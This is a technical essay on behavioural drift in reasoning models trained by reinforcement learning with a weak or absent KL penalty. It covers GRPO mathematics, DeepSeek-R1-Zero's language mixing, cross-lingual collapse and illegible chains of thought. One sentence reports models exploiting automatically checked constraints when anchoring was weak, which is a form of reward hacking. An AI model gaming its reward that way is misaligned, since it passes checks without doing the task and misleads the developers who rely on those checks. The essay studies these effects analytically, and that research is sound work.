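# Behavioural drift in reasoning models trained with a weak or absent KL penalty

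## What a KL penalty does, and what it takes to blame its absence

Behavioural drift happens when training changes behaviour that the designers did not set out to change. Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before giving a final answer, have shown several kinds of it. Some switch languages partway through their reasoning or produce reasoning that people struggle to follow. Others follow instructions less well than before, fabricate with more confidence, or write more. Many of these models learned to reason by reinforcement learning on maths and code, with a very small KL penalty or none. A KL penalty is a term in the training objective that penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, so a weak or absent penalty is a plausible cause of drift. There are other plausible causes, and the mathematics of the penalty rules out some of the simpler explanations involving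 it.

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned to continue text from a large corpus but has not been trained to follow instructions. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fine-tune the base model on example answers and then train it against a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. For maths and code, a program can check the answer instead, so developers can use an outcome reward, typically 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how the model got there. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes training a base model with such a reward, plus one for format, without first fine-tuning it on examples. Researchers now call this R1-Zero-style training.

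The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to each question, perhaps sixteen. The algorithm scores them and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, while a clipping rule limits how much a single update gains from a large change in those probabilities. The KL penalty compares the model with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model.

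In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert recounts that the first work applying human feedback to language models used a controller to adjust the KL penalty's weight, raising it when the model had drifted past a target distance and lowering it when the model had drifted less. Developers later settled on a small constant weight, and many recipes for training reasoning models then dropped the penalty. By 2026, the developers of two prominent Chinese model families, GLM-5 and Kimi, were training without one.

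### The objective and its optimum

Write $\pi$ for the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $R(y)$ for the reward of an output $y$ to some fixed question. Training with a KL penalty seeks

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,R(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

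The KL divergence is zero when the model and the reference have identical output distributions, and it grows as the model puts more probability on outputs that are rare under the reference. The KL coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Treat each probability $\pi(y)$ as a free variable, require that they sum to one, and set the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero:

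$$R(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains this proof in full. So the ideal result of training is the reference distribution, reweighted. An output that the reference model would never produce stays at zero, and everything else rises or falls by a factor that depends on its reward alone.

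Comparing two outputs $a$ and $b$ removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two consequences from this ratio. Outputs with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model, for any positive β. When rewards differ, the odds shift exponentially with the size of the gap. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward output by about 22,000. They were concerned with the loss of diversity among good answers, but the formula applies to any difference between $a$ and $b$, including style.

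### A reference model with two styles

As an invented example, suppose a reference model reasons in one language 90% of the time and mixes languages the other 10%. Mixing helps slightly: 62% of answers are correct when the model mixes languages, and 60% when it doesn't. How training changes the amount of mixing depends on what training can adjust.

Suppose first that the model can choose only between the two styles. Training can then respond only to their average rewards, which are 0.62 for mixing and 0.60 for the other style. The odds of mixing start at 1 to 9, and the optimum multiplies them by exp(0.02/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is 1.22, and mixing ends near 12%. At β = 0.01 it is 7.4, and mixing reaches 45%. At β = 0.001 it is nearly 500 million, and the model mixes almost 100% of the time, even though the 0.02 advantage is too small for many evaluations to detect.

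Now suppose training can adjust the probability of each output separately, and every correct answer earns a reward of 1 regardless of the language used in the reasoning. Under the reference model, 54% of outputs are correct and in one language, 6.2% are correct and mix languages, and 39.8% are wrong. When β is small, training nearly eliminates the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, so mixed-language outputs end up at 6.2/60.2, or 10.3%, of the total. They already reach this share at β = 0.1, and lowering β to 0.001 makes no visible difference.

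With the same numbers and the same penalty, mixing can therefore take over completely or hardly change. Takeover requires a model that cannot favour successful answers within a style, so it can increase its reward only by mixing more often. For mixing to stay stable, the model must be able to set the probability of every output independently, and the checker must reward all correct outputs equally. Both results assume that training reaches the optimum, which real runs may be too short to do.

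A neural network fits neither assumption well, because its outputs share parameters and an update on one answer moves others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a "strategy" as a set of answers that rise and fall together under training updates. They compared correct answers to a set of maths problems by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and found that pairs using the same solution method reinforced each other far more than pairs using different methods. They also generalise the two-style result, proving under assumptions about how the updates behave that the optimum puts nearly all probability on the best strategy once its reward lead over the runner-up is large enough relative to β. If "mixes languages" behaves as a strategy in this sense, the takeover case is the better guide. However, they measured solution methods, and whether answers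 that share a language pattern reinforce each other in the same way is an open empirical question. The arithmetic does establish that, at the optimum, a small positive β cannot by itself change a style that has no bearing on reward.

When β is exactly zero, the second calculation no longer applies, because the objective is just the total probability of a correct answer. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every distribution lying wholly on correct outputs is an optimum with the same score. An always-correct model that always mixes languages therefore scores the same as one that never does, and nothing in the objective brings the style back to 10%. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes the same observation but cautions that, although the reward permits collapse onto a single solution, not every optimiser necessarily ends there.

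When the objective leaves the style open, the course of training determines it. Lochab and colleagues analyse this process for GRPO. A correct solution that the model already produces often appears more times in the sampled group, receives a larger total update, and becomes still more common in the next group. In their analysis, the expected change in the log-odds between two correct solutions is proportional to the difference in their current probabilities. Once a solution's probability falls well below one over the group size, the model almost never samples it, so it cannot recover. In a toy setting with three correct outputs, where the whole distribution was visible throughout, the output that was most likely at the start ended with nearly all the probability. When the three started with equal probability, an arbitrary one came to dominate.

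This mechanism favours reasoning in one language, since that style starts nine times as common, so it would make mixing rarer. Removing the penalty removes a restoring force, but drift in a particular direction, such as towards mixing or longer outputs, still has to come from an advantage in reward, a bias in the algorithm, or chance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes lost diversity to pressure from the expected-reward objective and treats the KL term only as opposing that pressure.

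The difference between zero and a tiny positive β is sharper in theory than in a real run, because a tiny penalty has only a tiny effect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training against a checker that makes mistakes. It finds that any β above zero keeps the model from ending up with only wrong answers, but that the model can end up arbitrarily close to that extreme as β approaches zero.

### Why the same β can mean different things

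Ordering published runs by their nominal β values cannot show whether drift rises as β falls.

One reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward, σ. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in large groups this amounts to using a coefficient of βσ instead of β. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate $p$, σ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 on a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.1 on one it gets right 99% of the time. The effective coefficient on a question therefore falls about fivefold as the model masters it, even though β stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the resulting optimum in closed form, leaving out the clipping rule. In each round, the probability of correct outputs relative to wrong ones grows by a factor of about $\exp(1/(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}))$.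 All correct outputs share that factor, so the stable version of the two-style example still holds with this normalisation. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and only the penalty contributes to the gradient, though some recipes discard such groups.

Implementations also differ in how they estimate the KL divergence. Summing over all possible outputs is infeasible, so they estimate it from sampled tokens. The simplest estimator, k1, is the log of the ratio between the model's probability for a token and the reference model's. GRPO uses k3, which is $r-1-\log r$ with $r=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. It is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. Both estimators give the correct KL on average when the samples come from the current model, but training uses their gradients, which can still be wrong.

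The error in the gradient depends on whether a developer subtracts the KL estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that the optimiser differentiates. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the gradient for all four combinations of estimator (k1 or k3) and placement, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems with each. Only k1 in the reward has the correct gradient. With k1 in the loss, the expected gradient is zero, so a paper could report β = 0.1 for a run that had, in effect, no anchoring. Runs with this setting either matched those without a penalty or became unstable. With k3 in the reward, training partially or completely collapsed at every β they tried. GRPO uses k3 in the loss, which was stable but performed worse than k1 in the reward. With the same data and β = 0.05, the trained Qwen model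 scored 42.9% on college physics with k3 in the loss and 50.8% with k1 in the reward.

Vojnovic and Yun explain that, near a stationary point, the gradient of k3 in the loss is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence taken in the other direction. (They call this direction "reverse", while Shah and colleagues, like most of the field, call it "forward".) The optimum then multiplies each output's reference probability by $1/(1-a/\beta)$, where $a$ is the output's expected advantage, instead of by an exponential factor. Outputs with equal rewards still keep their reference odds, but the odds depend differently on a reward gap. The table shows the result for the model that can choose only between two styles, assuming large groups.

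| β | Mixing, plain objective | Rewards divided by σ | Rewards divided by σ, with GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 45% | 87% | 79% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 98% |

As the middle row shows, two papers could both report β = 0.01 and yet, with everything else equal, we would predict that mixing stays in the minority in one and dominates in the other. Even a conventional value of β may not keep the model close to the reference model. Vojnovic and Yun consider a question with two possible answers, one better than the other, and find that in large groups GRPO gives the better answer a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, provided the reference model gives it any chance. At β = 0.04, then the default in a widely used training library, that minimum is 99.8%.

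GRPO also weights its KL term incorrectly when the samples come from a slightly older copy of the model, as they usually do in large runs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify the missing correction in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

Averaging over tokens matters because reasoning models' answers vary so much in length. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a common form of GRPO in which the reward term and the penalty are both averaged over each answer's tokens. A token in a 10,000-token answer then has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant that omits the penalty and averages over all the tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight. A penalty placed in the reward instead adds up over the answer. At β = 0.001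 and a divergence of 0.01 per token, it subtracts 0.01 from the reward for a 1,000-token answer and 0.1 from the reward for a 10,000-token answer, so it discourages length as well as drift.

Finally, the reference model may change during training. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* resets it to the current model at the start of each outer iteration, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with β = 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. If training reaches its optimum between resets, the reweightings multiply, so $n$ rounds at a fixed reward produce the same model as a single round at β/$n$. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 would take the style-choosing model from 10% mixing to 45%. Light anchoring therefore includes both a very small coefficient and a larger one whose reference is repeatedly reset to the current model.

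### Rival causes, and how to tell them apart

If a model trained with little or no KL penalty shows unwanted behaviour, there are at least six possible explanations, and several can be true at once.

- Weak anchoring. The penalty was too small to outweigh a slight advantage in reward, or there was none and the behaviour wandered.
- The reward. An outcome reward pays nothing for readable reasoning or for admitting ignorance. If a guess sometimes earns 1 and "I don't know" always earns 0, training favours guessing.
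- The starting model. The behaviour may have been there all along. In the second version of the two-style example mixing stays near 10% because the reference model already mixed, and a stronger penalty would only preserve it. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes its model's language mixing to a base model trained on several languages, chiefly English and Chinese.
- Missing later training. Developers commonly follow reinforcement learning on maths with further fine-tuning and preference training. A model tested before those stages may lack manners that nobody had yet taught it, and then nothing has drifted.
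- Reasoning at inference. Writing thousands of tokens before answering might itself degrade the answer, for instance by putting distance between the model and its instructions. Running the same weights with the reasoning switched off or cut short would test this.
- Measurement error. Shah and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B on a standard maths test before any reinforcement learning and got 26.3% with its chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, and 43.0% without. Their best run at β = 0.05 reached 64.0%, which is a gain of 38 points or of 21 depending on the baseline. An artefact of that size could just as easily pass for drift.

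Two experiments can separate the effect of the KL penalty from the effect of the reward. One varies the penalty's coefficient, β, with the reward fixed, and the other varies the reward with β fixed. Both should keep the starting model, data, estimator, reset schedule and evaluation the same. If the behaviour fades as β rises, the penalty matters. If it fades when the reward changes, the reward matters. If it survives both changes, the next things to examine are the starting model, the missing training stages and the evaluation. Runs with different β should also be compared at equal accuracy. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as β rose, so a model trained with a high β may have drifted less only because it learned less.

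Both experiments can succeed, and then it makes little sense to divide the blame by percentage. Mroueh cites earlier work by Lambert and colleagues in which models exploited automatically checked constraints when the KL constraint was weak. The reward favoured the exploits and the weak penalty did too little to prevent them, so fixing either might have been enough. If a stronger penalty cures a behaviour, that shows anchoring can restrain it, but not that weak anchoring produced it.

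If raising β does not reduce the drift, that rules out only the weakness or absence of the usual KL term as the cause. A different penalty might still have helped. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with the usual KL term and models trained without it both forgot earlier abilities and became less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts. Penalties of another kind did better, including one that grows when the model stops producing outputs the reference model would produce.

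Comparisons between published models are rarely a clean version of either experiment. DeepSeek's move from R1-Zero to R1 resembles the second, since it kept β at 0.001 and added a reward for staying in one language, but it also changed the starting model. When a developer keeps its reward and KL coefficient secret, outsiders cannot run the test on that model and must rely on evidence from smaller models they can train themselves.

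## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: mixed languages in the chain of thought

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known example of a model that mixed languages after reinforcement learning on maths and code, was trained with a weak KL penalty, although people often cite it as having none. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek set the KL coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps during the 10,400-step training run. A small penalty with a frequently replaced reference does little to keep a model near its starting point, so the effect was close to that of having no penalty.

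### What replacing the reference does

Immediately after the reference is replaced, it is identical to the model, so the KL divergence is zero and the penalty has no effect. From then on, the penalty depends only on how far the model moves from the new reference. If the model has already started to mix languages when the reference is replaced, the new reference mixes them too, and the penalty discourages a return to the original pattern as well as further change.

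As the previous section explained, each round that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of mixing languages by the same factor, so $k$ such rounds act like a single round with a KL coefficient of β/$k$. R1-Zero's training contained 26 rounds of 400 steps. If each had reached its optimum, the run would have matched one with a fixed reference and a coefficient of about 0.00004.

For the model that can choose only between two styles, mixing languages had a reward advantage of 0.02. At β = 0.001, that is enough to make mixing nearly universal even if the reference model never changes. Replacing the reference makes a difference when the advantage is much smaller. Suppose mixing produces one extra correct answer in 10,000, an advantage of 0.0001. A model that starts at 10% mixing then ends at 11% with a fixed reference, but reaches 60% after 26 rounds if each round is trained to convergence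 and the reference is replaced between rounds.

The real periods may have ended well before the model converged. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 updates, so 400 steps used only 25 batches of fresh answers, covering 12,800 questions. If the model's style was still shifting when DeepSeek replaced the reference, each period multiplied the odds by less than the full factor, and the 60% figure is too high. Even so, a fixed reference would have limited the total shift however long training lasted, and replacing it removes that limit.

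DeepSeek wanted this freedom, explaining that a model can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps and that it updated the reference to balance exploration against stability. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, also refreshed their reference periodically while training models to reason more briefly. They feared that a model pushed to be brief would change too fast and forget how to reason, and they chose the refresh interval and β that gave the best accuracy. In both cases the penalty limited how fast the model changed, but not necessarily how far it eventually moved.

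### Chinese and English in one chain of thought

DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. It suspects the cause was the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages. R1-Zero's reward did not depend on language, and the questions used for reinforcement learning were also all in Chinese or English. In a later training stage, DeepSeek noticed that mixing was especially common when the questions were in several languages.

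This explains why the two languages were Chinese and English. It doesn't explain why the model would switch languages partway through a chain of thought, or show that it did so more often after training than before. Showing an increase would require mixing rates for the base model and R1-Zero on the same questions, but DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's mixing without giving a rate. The prompt may also have contributed, because a base model continues the text it is given. DeepSeek wrapped each question in a short English template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant, so a prompt with a Chinese question already contained both languages.

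R1-Zero's language mixing could therefore be drift or a habit of the base model that training had not removed. The experiments DeepSeek ran for R1-Zero's successor give stronger evidence of drift.

### What changed between R1-Zero and R1

The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used the same learning rate as R1-Zero, the same β of 0.001 and the same 16 answers per question, and it also replaced the reference model every 400 steps. GRPO's other restraint, the clipping rule, was also loose. DeepSeek set the clip ratio to 10, so clipping limited the gain from making an answer more probable only once its probability had risen elevenfold within a batch.

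Before training DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought made from R1-Zero's output, a step it had skipped for R1-Zero. It sampled several attempts at each problem, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and discarded those that mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some chains in a more conversational style, and a language model rewrote others using these as examples. DeepSeek also instructed its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

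The other difference was a language consistency reward, the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}.$$

DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward. A chain half in the wrong language therefore lowers the reward by 0.5, while a correct answer adds 1. In the two-style example, suppose a mixed chain has 80% of its words in the target language. Mixing then gains 0.02 from better accuracy and loses 0.2 from the language reward, a net loss of 0.18. At β = 0.1 the optimum has about 2% mixing, down from 10%, and at β = 0.001 it has practically none. The language reward is more effective when the KL penalty is weak, because the freedom that lets a model drift into mixing also lets it move away when the reward changes.

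DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward separately on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model. Although this model had learned from the same kind of readable examples, its language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning without the reward, but remained stable with it. With the reward, scores were comparable on a maths benchmark and slightly lower on a coding benchmark.

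This is better evidence of drift than anything published about R1-Zero itself, since consistency started higher and fell during training. It also shows that readable examples alone did not prevent the drift. If the two runs differed only in the reward, they are one of the two experiments proposed in the previous section, the one that varies the reward and keeps β fixed. Changing the reward was enough to stop the drift. DeepSeek does not state the KL coefficient for these runs and did not add a third run with a stronger penalty, so we can't tell from the ablation whether a stronger penalty would also have worked.

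R1's first stage used the same KL coefficient and reference-replacement schedule as R1-Zero but mixed languages less, so light anchoring is not sufficient to produce the degree of mixing seen in R1-Zero. The comparison can't show how much of the reduction came from the fine-tuning and how much from the reward, because DeepSeek introduced them together. The fine-tuning also changed the effect of the penalty. For the first 400 steps, R1's reference was a model that had already learned to reason in the language of the question, so the same β pulled R1 towards different behaviour.

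The loss of accuracy is just as hard to trace to one cause. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, R1-Zero scored 77.9%. The fine-tuned model that began R1's training scored 59.0%, and the first reinforcement learning stage raised this to 74.0%. DeepSeek attributes the lower starting score to the small number of fine-tuning examples. The remaining 3.9-point gap could come from that weaker start, the language reward, or a shorter run.

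These changes did not eliminate language mixing. When DeepSeek collected chains of thought from the resulting model for further fine-tuning, it again had to filter out some that mixed languages. It kept the language reward in the final reinforcement learning stage, and it warns that the released R1 may reason and respond in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

### Mixing in other reasoning models

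Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, measured how common language mixing is. They gave models from DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team logic puzzles in six languages and multiple-choice questions in fifteen. A language detector labelled each line of the reasoning and of the final answer. They then averaged each language's share over all the samples and calculated the entropy of these averages, which is zero when everything is in one language and rises as the shares become more equal.

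The models mostly reasoned in the language of the question when it was English or Chinese. They mixed languages much more when the question was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, usually with English or Chinese. On the logic puzzles, R1's entropy was 0.02 for English questions, 0.08 for Chinese, 0.22 for Hindi and 0.48 for French. The final answers mostly stayed in the user's language even when the reasoning did not. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that supervises or rewards the final answer but leaves the reasoning unconstrained.

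Mixing also increased with difficulty. For the version of R1 distilled into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, it rose from 0.51 to 0.84 over the same range. Science and technical subjects produced more mixing than the humanities, although the models were no less accurate on them.

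Entropy measures the variety of languages across a set of answers, which is related to, but not quite the same as, the mixing within a chain of thought that DeepSeek saw in R1-Zero. If half of a model's chains are entirely in French and half entirely in English, its entropy is high even though no chain switches language. Entropy also misses mismatches between the language of the question and the language of the reasoning, so a model that reasons entirely in English about every Arabic question has an entropy of zero.

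The comparison also covers finished models with different training histories and does not vary the KL penalty, but one of its results bears on whether mixing requires reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 examples, and did not apply reinforcement learning to them. Wang and colleagues compared three of these distilled models with the models they came from, and average entropy rose each time, from 0.10 to 0.18, from 0.17 to 0.26 and from 0.07 to 0.23. A weak KL penalty can't have caused these increases directly, because this fine-tuning doesn't use one.

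DeepSeek had also removed mixed-language chains from the reasoning examples, so the distilled models were probably not just copying them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples were mostly in English and Chinese, which would strengthen the models' tendency to reason in those languages whatever language the user wrote in. If so, the composition of the fine-tuning data could cause much of the mixing that users of other languages see.

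An outcome reward will favour language mixing if it helps the model reach the right answer. To test whether it does, Wang and colleagues blocked every token outside a chosen script while the model reasoned. On Hindi questions, forcing the reasoning into Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms, depending on the model. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, reasoning in the question's own script gave the lowest accuracy. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one of them. The benefit therefore seems to come from switching to a language in which the model reasons well, rather than from alternating between two such languages.

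R1-Zero alternated between its two strongest languages, so there is less reason to expect a large advantage from mixing. The slight loss on coding when DeepSeek suppressed mixing is weak evidence of a small one. However, Wang and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues in which unmixed answers to logic puzzles were more accurate. That correlation could be misleading, because if models mix more on hard questions, mixed answers will be wrong more often even if mixing does no harm.

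### Collapse into a dominant language

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tracks language use during reinforcement learning. The researchers translated GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models on one language at a time, rewarding only correct answers. In several runs the reasoning switched almost entirely to English, which the researchers call cross-lingual collapse. The table shows six of the fifteen runs, scored on translated GSM8K test questions.

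| Model and language of the questions | Accuracy before and after | Words in that language before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, Chinese | 25.5% → 59.8% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
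| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |

OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English text, collapsed in all five languages. The two more multilingual models, Llama and Qwen, kept Chinese and Japanese. Llama also kept Thai but not Ukrainian, while Qwen kept Ukrainian but not Thai. Size made no obvious difference, since a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model collapsed in both languages tested and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed in neither.

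In the Ukrainian run, Llama switched to reasoning in English between about step 100 and step 250, and its accuracy rose sharply over the same steps. According to the researchers, the model occasionally reasons in English about a Ukrainian question, and those attempts succeed more often. GRPO makes them more probable, so more of the next batch is in English. Results from a larger OLMo model trained on Chinese questions fit this account. Before training, it solved 35.8% of the problems in English but not in Chinese. After training, that share fell to 9.9%. The model seems to have learned to use its stronger English reasoning on Chinese questions.

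The researchers used slightly modified training settings from SimpleRL, an earlier open project. They do not report a KL coefficient, so it is unclear how strongly these runs were anchored. However, some comparisons within the study vary other factors, and each of those factors controlled the collapse.

One factor was the difficulty of the training problems. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, 94.0% of the words Qwen used on the test questions were still Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training data, the figure was 14.5%, and accuracy on a harder test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. This matches what Wang and colleagues found in finished models. A natural explanation is that switching to English helps more on hard problems than on easy ones.

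The sampling temperature during training also mattered. When the researchers lowered it from 1.0 to 0.8, which makes less probable tokens rarer, 81.2% of Llama's words stayed Ukrainian instead of 0.3%, and its accuracy was 65.6% instead of 70.9%. The reward still favoured English, but presumably the model now sampled English too rarely for training to reinforce it.

The researchers also tried DeepSeek's language reward at half weight. Llama then wrote 81.6% of its words in Ukrainian and reached 62.5% accuracy, losing about half of the accuracy gained from training. The reward reduced accuracy far more than in DeepSeek's own ablation, probably because Llama is much weaker in Ukrainian than DeepSeek's model is in Chinese or English. Discarding answers that were mostly in English and sampling again worked slightly better, with 88.0% Ukrainian words and 63.8% accuracy.

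Qwen kept using Korean, even with the harder problems, when it was fine-tuned without reinforcement learning on Korean translations of worked solutions. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning is uniquely prone to language collapse, because every solution the model imitated was in Korean.

### Does a return to English count as drift?

The researchers translated the training data because they wanted reasoning in the target language, so the switch to English is behavioural drift in the sense used here. It is less clear that the models moved away from their pretrained behaviour, because their pretraining text was mostly English and the collapse could be described as a return to their strongest language.

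That description confuses how often a language occurs in the training data with how a model responds to a particular prompt. A KL penalty compares the trained model's probabilities with the reference model's for the same prompt. Text that begins in Ukrainian usually continues in Ukrainian, so a pretrained model would probably continue a Ukrainian question in Ukrainian, even if most of its training data was English. Before reinforcement learning, Llama's reasoning on these questions was more than 80% Ukrainian. That earlier model is the usual choice of reference, and switching to English is a large departure from it, so the penalty opposes the switch.

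The strength of the KL penalty needed to prevent the collapse depends on how much English improves accuracy. A rough estimate assumes that 16% of Llama's answers were entirely in English at the start, matching its initial share of English words, and that English reasoning succeeds 17 percentage points more often, matching the accuracy gain from training. Under the plain KL objective with a fixed reference, the optimum for a model that can choose only between the two languages is English almost 100% of the time at β = 0.001, 93% at β = 0.04, a conventional value, and 51% at β = 0.1. If these assumptions are anywhere near right, an ordinary KL penalty would not have prevented the collapse, and one strong enough to prevent it would also have held back much of the learning.

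The reward and the gap between the model's languages push it towards English hard enough to overcome penalties that most developers would consider normal, so it would be misleading to blame the collapse on weak anchoring. R1-Zero may be different. If mixing Chinese with English had only a small advantage, a conventional β with a fixed reference could have kept mixing close to the base model's rate. It is unknown whether that rate was low enough to satisfy users.

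### Looking for the direct test

As of October 2026, no published study of language mixing appears to have varied β with the reward fixed while tracking the languages in the reasoning.

Recent work on multilingual reasoning uses the reward to keep the model in the right language. *LANG* (2026) sets β to zero, which it describes as common practice, and gives a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct, the format is right, and both the reasoning and the answer are in the language of the question. *Think Natively* (2025) keeps a KL term but also adds a language consistency reward. These choices suggest that developers do not count on the KL penalty to preserve language, but they do not show how well it would do so.

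Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, examine how training pressure changes wording within English. They fine-tuned a model under a length penalty, and it learned to choose shorter grammatical variants even where this made its language less like a human's. The preference spread to constructions that had not appeared in training. This supports the idea that an incentive can change a model's wording beyond the cases it was trained on, but choosing a shorter phrase is a different behaviour from switching between languages.

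Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, use "language drift" to mean unusual, nonstandard and apparently nonsensical language in chains of thought. They prove that optimising for automatically checked rewards permits unlimited drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not. In their experiments, drift arose specifically on novel reasoning tasks, where the base model could not already produce the required behaviour. This fits the pattern of more language mixing on harder problems, and it gives a reason to expect more drift as developers train on tasks further beyond the base model's abilities.

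Their last result is that training cannot constrain language drift without also constraining expected reward. If it holds generally, a KL penalty strong enough to keep a model's language in place must reduce performance somewhat. The second version of the two-style example is an exception, because a model there can be right every time without ever mixing languages, so forbidding mixing does not reduce performance. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how closely success is tied to the language a model reasons in. For Llama on Ukrainian maths the tie was strong, and keeping the language lowered accuracy by seven to nine points. In DeepSeek's ablation, there was a slight loss on coding and no clear loss on maths.

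## Unreadable chains of thought in R1, o3 and small test models

Some reasoning models have produced chains of thought that nobody can follow, unlike those that switch between English and Chinese, which a reader of both languages can still understand. The best-known measurements came from a 2025 study that included DeepSeek-R1, but a 2026 rerun suggests that most of R1's gibberish was caused by the company hosting the model, not by its training. The strange wording of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025, is better established. OpenAI has not published o3's KL settings, so the evidence on the penalty itself comes from much smaller models.

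### Different kinds of illegible text

Researchers have used "illegible" for several problems with different causes, one of which is foreign words in the reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 (both are OpenAI models). The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, so a translator could recover the meaning.

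Compressed notes are a different problem. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 with a length penalty, and the model drops verbs and spaces as its reasoning goes on. In puzzles about events named after animals, it shortens "Dog" to "Dg". A patient reader can decode these abbreviations, but they don't save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and restoring the full words in one 92-token passage shortens it to 89 tokens. The model is probably imitating the way people write hurried notes.

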